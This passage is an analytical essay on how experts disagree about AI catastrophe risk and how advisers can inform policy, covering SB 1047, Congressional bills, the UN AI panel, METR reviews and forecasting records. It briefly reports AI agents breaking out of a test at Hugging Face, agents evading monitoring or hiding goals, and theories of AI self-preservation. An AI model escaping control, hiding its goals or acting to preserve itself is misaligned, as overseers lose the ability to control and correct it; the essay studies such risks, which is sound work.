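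Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) take a position between alarm and dismissal in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take time to adapt. They think AI may automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to learn from. The objection applies equally to LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's. But an official who ignores all the estimates still has to act or wait, and under the cost-loss rule either choice implies a view about the probability.

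Whether the spread in estimates matters depends on the policy. Suppose compulsory safety audits would do a thousandth as much harm as a catastrophe and would prevent one catastrophe in 20. They would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 2%, so LeCun is the only person in the table whose estimate would justify rejecting them. A worldwide halt might do 30% as much harm as a catastrophe, counting the cures and wealth it would delay. Even if the halt were certain to work, it would be worthwhile at Christiano's 46% but not at Hinton's public figure.

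Some advocates claim more agreement than exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, poses a significant threat of catastrophe. One of the surveys it cites found that 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower.

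### What they disagree about

Two experts with different probabilities may disagree about the facts, while two with the same probability may disagree about nearly everything else.

| Type of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts | Whether AI trained by present methods will resist human control |
| Timing | Whether AI that improves itself will arrive in a year or in decades |
| Policy | Whether to build it carefully, regulate it or ban it |
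| Values | How much risk is acceptable in exchange for cures and wealth |
| Interests | Who gains money or influence if officials believe the warning |

Some of the factual disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the relevant ideas. Intelligibberish cites a finding that only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Those who knew the theory were more worried, either because learning about it alarmed them or perhaps because people who are already worried are more likely to study it.

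Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could accept that date and still expect society to change slowly.

Experts who give similar probabilities can still disagree about policy. Amodei and Bengio have both given figures of around 20%, but Amodei runs a company that builds some of the most powerful AI, while Bengio advises people who prioritise safety to leave such companies, as the newsletter Transformer reported in October 2026.

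Experts' interests are hard to separate from their sincere beliefs. An essay on the blog Schneier on Security (2023) argued that some factions in the debate were motivated by business revenue and others by national security, and that lawmakers who missed these motives would misjudge the consequences. Sceptics at AI companies have salaries and shares to protect, and safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously.

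### "Not a safe AI company"

In November 2026, people who shared many of Anthropic's fears publicly condemned it. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks runs, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories wrote that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

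Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills. When Coxon resigned, he described Anthropic's rationale as the belief that no rival will act as responsibly, so it has the best chance of learning to build powerful AI safely. He called this being "locked in a race to get there first" in a message quoted by Fortune (2026).

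The disagreement is about whether having a cautious company such as Anthropic at the front makes the AI race safer or faster. Estimating the probability of catastrophe cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what rivals would have done without Anthropic. There is much firmer evidence that Anthropic changed its pause commitments, which is a fair reason to trust its promises less. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to others, but this was already true when Anthropic made the commitments.

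The signatories included Yampolskiy and Soares, who expect catastrophe, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long dismissed such fears. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Hendrycks said that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". Unlike the rival petitions on COVID-19, which set scientists against each other, this text was signed by people who disagree profoundly about the danger. It shows legislators that many different people distrust Anthropic's marketing, but not how likely a catastrophe is or whether Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company, now worth about $1 trillion, as losing the allies who helped to make it.

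### Britain, 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, is one of the few leaders to have cited disagreement among experts when explaining a decision. In a speech on 26 October 2023, days before he hosted an international summit on AI safety, he told people not to lose sleep over extinction, because "some experts think it will never happen at all". He said governments should prepare anyway because the consequences would be so serious. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and argued against rushing to pass laws about something nobody yet fully understood.

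The disagreement therefore did not stop Sunak from taking the warnings seriously, but it may have helped steer him towards testing rather than binding rules. He also wanted Britain to attract AI companies, which would have made him reluctant to regulate even if the experts had agreed.

### California, 2024

The disagreement soon bore on a practical question, whether California should pass SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued over models that caused, or imminently threatened, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

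Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill and jointly called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. LeCun opposed it, saying that "delusional think-tanks" were promoting an illusion of existential risk. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also opposed it, arguing that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She said it would also damage academic research and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

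A legislator would have seen LeCun and Li as two eminent researchers on the same side, but LeCun disputed the danger, while Li mainly disputed the remedy. Better evidence about AI's capabilities might have answered LeCun's objection, whereas amendments might have satisfied Li.

Both sides also had interests in the outcome. Li had co-founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Hendrycks, whose center's political arm co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that tested AI for safety. He gave up his stake that summer after critics pointed out the conflict of interest. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

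Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after both houses had passed it by large margins. He wrote that a law based on a model's size could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the rules ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting, and said that regulation should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

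Newsom did not give the experts' disagreement as a reason. The closest he came was at a conference 12 days earlier, where he distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. Other politicians did use the disagreement, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who called the bill ill-informed and cited Li.

Economic interest explains the veto at least as well. Newsom began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Several of the largest wanted him to reject the bill. If that was his motive, Li's objections would have given him some cover, but he could also have found them persuasive.

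His next steps suggest he did not reject all regulation. He asked Li and two other academics to lead a group on AI policy, which reported in June 2025. That September he signed a lighter bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The companies found these requirements easier to accept than audits and lawsuits, so objections to the first bill's design and lobbying against it both help explain why a weaker law succeeded.

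### Washington, 2025

The Trump administration was more hostile to the warnings. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute.

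David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the president on AI, attacked the forecasters' record in August. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, because they had predicted that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the rest behind, whereas the leading models were performing about equally well. The leading companies were close together, but most of the warnings concerned later years and could still come true. Forecasters who had predicted a sudden take-off without saying how likely it was made it easier for Sacks to say they had already been proved wrong.

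In October Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated the danger to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. He was attacking Anthropic's honesty as an adviser, so the company could not answer him by making more accurate forecasts. The accusation also suited an administration that wanted to outpace China and had the support of technology investors. That August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had helped launch a network of political committees with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

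### Congress, 2026

Industry warnings became much louder in September 2026, when several AI leaders, including Amodei, called for slower development. Trump called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said fears of extinction were overstated. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Johnson told reporters that companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) quotes Trump blaming "negative forces", whom he did not identify.

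Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports Republican senators' responses to the warnings. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee in charge of AI legislation, described "what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning the pursuit of profit through government favours. Rick Scott recalled that when he was governor of Florida, companies had asked him for regulation because they did not want competition. He added that people with families "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family".

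Scott and the people who signed the statement against Anthropic had noticed the same contradiction, that the company builds and sells a technology it says could cause extinction. The signatories concluded that its conduct was reckless, and Scott that its warning was insincere. The contradiction invites both reactions, but the senators' suspicion cannot explain the warnings of Coxon, who gave up his job, or of academics such as Bengio.

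These politicians talked about China, the companies' motives and the merits of self-regulation, and none of them cited disagreement among scientists. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that AI companies' chief executives had suddenly appeared to agree on regulation, while Congress had not. That suggests unanimity among experts would not have been enough to unite Congress, though the evidence is imperfect because the chief executives have money at stake and legislators may have suspected them of colluding.

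Legislators who wanted to act had very different proposals.

| Proposal | Main idea |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Large developers publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report incidents; federal law overrides state laws on AI development for three years |
| Bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control |
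| Bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Powerful models need a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security gains new power to order shutdowns |
| Bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and others | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department for AI |

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 23 September that Sanders had unveiled the bill. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) said he was due to hold a briefing for senators a week earlier. The speakers were to be Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. Hinton and Tegmark had long warned of catastrophe, so senators who relied on the briefing would have heard little from the sceptics.

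Safety advocates also disagreed among themselves. In June one safety group said an early draft of the Obernolte and Trahan bill did too little about the dangers, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Some advocates and Democrats particularly disliked the clause that overrides state laws. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about that clause. A single national rule is easier to follow, but without the clause, state laws would still apply if Congress passed something weak.

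In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to order the block (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

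Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would need no licence, so they might compete to offer companies the least demanding checks. The draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of failing to block it. Hashim also credited the draft with better rules on companies' security and on AI that automates research. He thought the government's recent treatment of Anthropic had left the company more anxious to protect itself. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic defended the draft's "sensible policies" and promised to rewrite the clause on state laws.

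The burden of proof in such a law determines who benefits when experts disagree. If the evaluators put the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 10% and the company's own experts put it at 1%, a judge looking for an imminent danger would probably allow the release. If the company had to prove that its model was safe, the same disagreement would probably delay the release. A company that expects its critics to exaggerate has an honest reason, as well as a commercial one, to want to avoid that burden.

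Coxon and Turner testified at a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills. According to Gioino, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say at the hearing how big the risk was. The only probabilities the council heard came from people who had left the industry's largest companies.

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers disagreed with the president and said they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules. Like Amodei and Bengio, Tillis and Sanders both accepted that there was a danger but drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

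## What can AI safety researchers who advise governments learn from these cases?

AI safety researchers who warn of catastrophe talk to the same kinds of officials and reporters as volcanologists and epidemiologists did. But they warn of a different danger, which limits what they can learn from the earlier cases.

### Where the comparison fails

Nobody has a base rate for AI catastrophes. At Popocatépetl, volcanologists could estimate the odds of a large eruption from thousands of years of past ones. Advisers on AI have only a few years of history, with no catastrophe in them. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were a constant *p*, the chance of having none in the four years since ChatGPT's release would be (1 − *p*)⁴. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 53%, so four years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the yearly chance is low. The yearly chance is probably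 not constant either, because companies keep releasing more capable models. Extinction can never have a base rate, since nobody would be left to record it. An adviser who predicts extinction by a certain date can therefore lose credibility when the date passes, but can't regain it by being proved right.

Unlike volcanologists, some AI safety advisers work for the companies that create the danger they warn about. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted an employee of one such company. Officials may wonder whether such a warning serves the employer, or why the researcher still works there. But these companies have the strongest models and the records of what those models did, so officials who refused to listen to company employees would lose some of the best-informed advisers.

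AI safety researchers are warning about a crisis with no clear date. On St Vincent, the eruption showed within about a day that the warning about the volcano was right. Forecasts of when AI will improve itself without human help range from 2027 to decades from now. Each year without a crisis lets sceptics call the warnings false, although most of the warnings were about later years.

Many of the disputes are also about values. Volcanologists cannot stop an eruption, so officials only have to decide who should move and when. Governments can slow or stop AI development, but doing so would delay cures and economic growth. Better forecasting won't settle how much risk to accept in exchange for those benefits.

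### Ranges and reasons

The experiments with unemployment figures suggest that advisers lose little credibility by giving a numerical range. An adviser on AI could say, "I think there is a 5% to 30% chance that we permanently lose control of AI by 2050. I would lower that to 5% if companies could reliably detect models that hide their goals." This estimate specifies the event and the period, which many published estimates of "doom" leave out. The official can also check the adviser's reason with other experts.

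Strong warnings are less useful without a probability, because an official who learns only that there is no guarantee of safety cannot tell a 0.1% risk from a 50% risk. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement is true and is not a categorical prediction, but volcanologists also could not have guaranteed in 1976 that La Soufrière would kill nobody.

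Giving a range has drawbacks. Reporters may print only one end of it, such as the 30%. Without a base rate, both ends are personal judgements, and putting numbers on them can make them look more scientific than they are. An adviser who gives a range may also lose influence to a colleague who sounds certain.

### Measures that make sense at both 2% and 50%

In 1976, Russell Alexander proposed stockpiling the swine flu vaccine. His plan was sensible whether the chance of a pandemic was 2% or 50%, so the advisers could support it without agreeing on the odds. AI safety researchers who advise governments can look for measures that also make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

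If a measure costs *C* and prevents only a share *r* of disasters that would each cost *L*, the threshold in the cost-loss rule becomes *C*/(*rL*).

As an example with invented figures, suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, which is less than the world produces in a year and a low estimate for an event that causes mass death. Requiring companies to monitor their AI agents and report incidents might cost $50 billion and prevent one in ten such catastrophes. A long worldwide halt to development might cost $15 trillion in lost benefits and prevent half of them.

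| | Cost | Expected benefit at 2% | Expected benefit at 50% | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reports | $0.05 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $5 trillion | 0.5% |
| Worldwide halt | $15 trillion | $1 trillion | $25 trillion | 30% |

Two advisers who put the risk at 2% and 50% should both support monitoring, and could tell a minister so together, although they would still disagree about the halt. Their agreement depends heavily on how well monitoring works. If it prevented just one catastrophe in 100, it would be justified only if the risk were above 5%, and the adviser who put the risk at 2% would be right to oppose it. Experts may therefore help officials more by studying how well each measure works than by arguing over the probability of catastrophe.

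The drawback is that a measure everybody accepts can seem sufficient. For the adviser who puts the risk at 50%, the halt is worth $10 trillion after costs, and monitoring only about $5 trillion. This adviser should support monitoring but also say that it is far from enough.

### Findings, policy wishes and employers

In Guadeloupe, Allègre's side slipped from supplying facts into judging how much risk was acceptable. The UN Scientific Panel on AI, whose mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", has a similar difficulty. When it released its first report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." He called this "my message" (UN, 2026), so listeners could tell that a politician was speaking. But the scientists themselves wrote in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that "legal incentives are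 needed" to make companies develop safer systems. A minister who dislikes regulation could use that sentence to dismiss the scientific findings around it.

Advisers can still make recommendations. They can put them in a separate paragraph and state the value judgement behind them, for example, "I would accept a 1% risk for these benefits, but not 10%."

Advisers should also disclose their employers and funders before somebody else does. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The list of members at the front of the panel's report gives their countries but not their employers. Such ties do not make the findings wrong, but they look worse when a journalist uncovers them, as Britain's government found when newspapers revealed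 who attended its secret SAGE meetings.

Disclosing a vested interest gives opponents a reason to dismiss an adviser, though probably a weak one, since vested interests made little difference to readers in van Antwerpen and colleagues' experiments. Past employers matter too. Joe Benton wrote publicly about leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). METR reviews Anthropic's safety claims, so officials who rely on those reviews should know about his move.

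### Correcting officials

The scientists at L'Aquila could have corrected the official who told residents, in their name, that there was "no danger". Officials can also exaggerate a danger, as the US health secretary did over swine flu in 1976.

AI safety researchers may find this second kind of error harder to correct because it helps their cause. If a senator who wants regulation says that scientists expect AI to kill everyone, an adviser who estimated a 10% chance should reply, "I said 10%, and I think that is high enough to justify the bill." If the adviser stays silent, opponents can later quote the exaggeration as the adviser's own failed prediction.

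An official embarrassed by a public correction may stop asking for advice. Advisers can reduce this risk by agreeing with officials at the start that they may publicly correct any account of their views. In 1995, the scientists on Montserrat instead agreed to leave all public statements to the authorities.

### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

If Brousse had said in August 1976 that a lack of fresh glass in the ash would make him much less worried, the analysis from Los Alamos would have been harder to keep quiet.

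An AI sceptic could make a similar commitment. Suppose the sceptic puts the chance that present training methods will lead to a loss of control at 5%. If the danger is real, the sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that within two years AI agents will break out of a test and hide it. If the danger is not real, the sceptic puts that chance at 20%. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate of the danger should rise to (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 14%. If it does not happen, the estimate should fall to (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.8), or about 2.6%.

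Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. A sceptic who had published the rule beforehand could have raised the estimate without seeming to give in to pressure.

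The test chosen may be a bad one, or companies might train the warning sign out of their models without removing its cause. A commitment also means little if the person who made it can quietly change it. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. The report under review, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also announced an updated threshold. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the update, but outsiders can judge such reasons only if the company also publishes how its models did against the old threshold.

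### Track records

Advisers on AI have made some forecasts that researchers can already check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

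| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

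Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports Montserrat's practice of pooling estimates.

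All four results in the table came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent evidence that the subject experts are more credible on AI than the superforecasters. If they count as a single surprise, the odds are only about 3 to 1 in the experts' favour. Treating them as independent, by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result and multiplying the four ratios, would give odds of about 65 to 1.

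Scored forecasts could partly replace the test questions that Montserrat's scientists answered. Forecasts are closer to the subject than a question about the cost of a past evacuation, and nobody can look up the answers. The scores can show which advisers are overconfident, and they are a reasonable basis for weighting advisers' forecasts for the next year or two.

Records of accuracy on short-term questions are much less help in estimating the long-term risk. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on those questions and how likely they thought catastrophe was by 2100. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold similar views about catastrophe, giving more weight to the accurate ones will hardly change the combined estimate. Predicting a test score is also a different skill from judging whether a powerful AI would resist control.

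Short-term forecasts would be more useful if they covered the early branches of an event tree. Advisers could forecast how many companies will report an agent that evaded its monitoring next year, or whether regulators will be able to stop a model that a company has already released. Making these forecasts would take the advisers some time and might embarrass them. The next batch of answers from the 2022 tournament is not due until 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and subject experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

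### Joint reports

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), one of governments' two main joint reports on AI risk, grew out of Britain's 2023 summit. Bengio chairs it, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts. The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations. Its writers and senior advisers include people who disagree strongly about the risk of catastrophe, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and the report lists most of them with an institution.

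The report by Bengio and colleagues explains why experts disagree about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe. The disagreement comes down to three questions: how capable AI will become, whether it will tend to use its capabilities against people, and what access people will give it. Knowing this can help officials ask better questions. But the section does not give the number of experts who hold each view or the probabilities they assign, so officials cannot tell an even split from a small group of dissenters. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or any contributor, which makes it hard to score anyone on its judgements later.

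The UN panel's mandate is to document "consensus and disagreements". Its members affirmed broad agreement with their first report, but none has to endorse every point. On AI agents, the panel wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act, but did not say whether any member disagreed. It was more careful about the Hugging Face incident, separating what had happened from what might follow. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. The official at L'Aquila failed to distinguish uncertainty about a danger from evidence of safety.

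Critics have focused on the UN panel's independence. Besides the complaint about donors, the US government voted against appointing the members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former UN negotiator for developing countries, argues that such panels depend for their authority on a fragile balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. The panel could publish how many members hold each view, but members might then face pressure from their governments.

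Both reports can also be criticized because Bengio, who helps lead them, has publicly put the risk of catastrophe at about 20%. The US Surgeon General's committee on smoking, by contrast, excluded anyone who had taken a public position. Bengio and at least two other people, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on both reports, so agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than if separate groups had written them.

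Large reports also go out of date quickly. The 2026 safety report, which covered evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long periods. Five months after it came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the UN Scientific Panel on AI publishes short briefs between its annual reports, and the next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027.

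### METR's graded verdict

A review by METR shows how an adviser can give a graded verdict on a single question. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low. The review gave separate answers to questions that advisers often merge.

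| Question | METR's answer in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Was the risk low? | Probably yes |
| Why? | Mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training |
| Was Anthropic's evidence good enough? | No, it was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| Would Anthropic's methods detect a higher risk? | METR was not confident that they would |

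Like the IPCC, METR kept the likelihood of an event separate from the quality of the evidence. Its second answer may be the most useful to an official. If the models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to do great harm, the reassurance will no longer hold as they improve. A study cited by the UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. An official could therefore reasonably allow the current models and demand better evidence for the next ones.

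The weakness of such a verdict is that people can quote only half of it. "METR agrees that the risk was low" is accurate, but it is the kind of summary that misled L'Aquila's residents. METR could make its verdict harder to quote selectively by putting both judgements in one sentence and saying what "low" means, since a yearly risk of 1 in 450 was enough to justify moving people on Montserrat.

METR's reviews also show the limits of checking a company from outside. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. They disclosed this and said that the company had removed nothing and that they had not changed any conclusions. In November, METR had much more access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence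 its researchers found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. The researchers listed the kinds of evidence they could not discuss and said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

METR has also been open about revising its own work. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". METR published both the original and updated versions of this review, with an appendix on how they differed.

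### Advisers who are nearly certain

Advisers who think that disaster is nearly certain if companies keep building more powerful AI can fairly object that hedging would be dishonest. An adviser who believes that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but tells a minister only that "experts have concerns", falsely reassures the minister. At Armero, officials took the scientists' uncertainty about the date of the eruption as a reason to wait. Benton wrote that "humanity may not survive this transition", which a reader could take to mean 5% or 90%.

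AI safety advisers can be well calibrated without sounding moderate. Someone who thinks an outcome is 95% likely should say so, because lowering the figure to seem reasonable is as misleading as raising it to get attention. Hinton lowers his figure out of deference to other experts, but he tells people that he does. Officials can use both his own estimate and the adjusted one if they know which is which.

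Calibrated advisers have good grounds when they say they are 95% sure. They are wrong about only one in 20 such claims, and few people manage this on hard questions. Even the experts who forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic were overconfident. Advisers who have never scored their forecasts against outcomes have little evidence that they are exceptions.

Breaking the argument into steps is a useful check on an adviser's confidence. If disaster requires five things to happen and each has a 95% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To reach 95%, each step would need about a 99% chance. Pessimists can answer that survival, not disaster, requires several things to go right. If it requires three and each has a 40% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 6.4%. Advisers should therefore say which description they think is correct and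 why, since most of the disagreement may be about that.

An adviser who still puts the probability at 95% after these checks should say so and recommend drastic action. The official also needs to know that most experts give much lower figures, what the adviser thinks those experts have missed, and what the adviser predicts will happen within the next year or two if the 95% estimate is right. Without such a forecast, the official cannot test the claim until it is too late to act.
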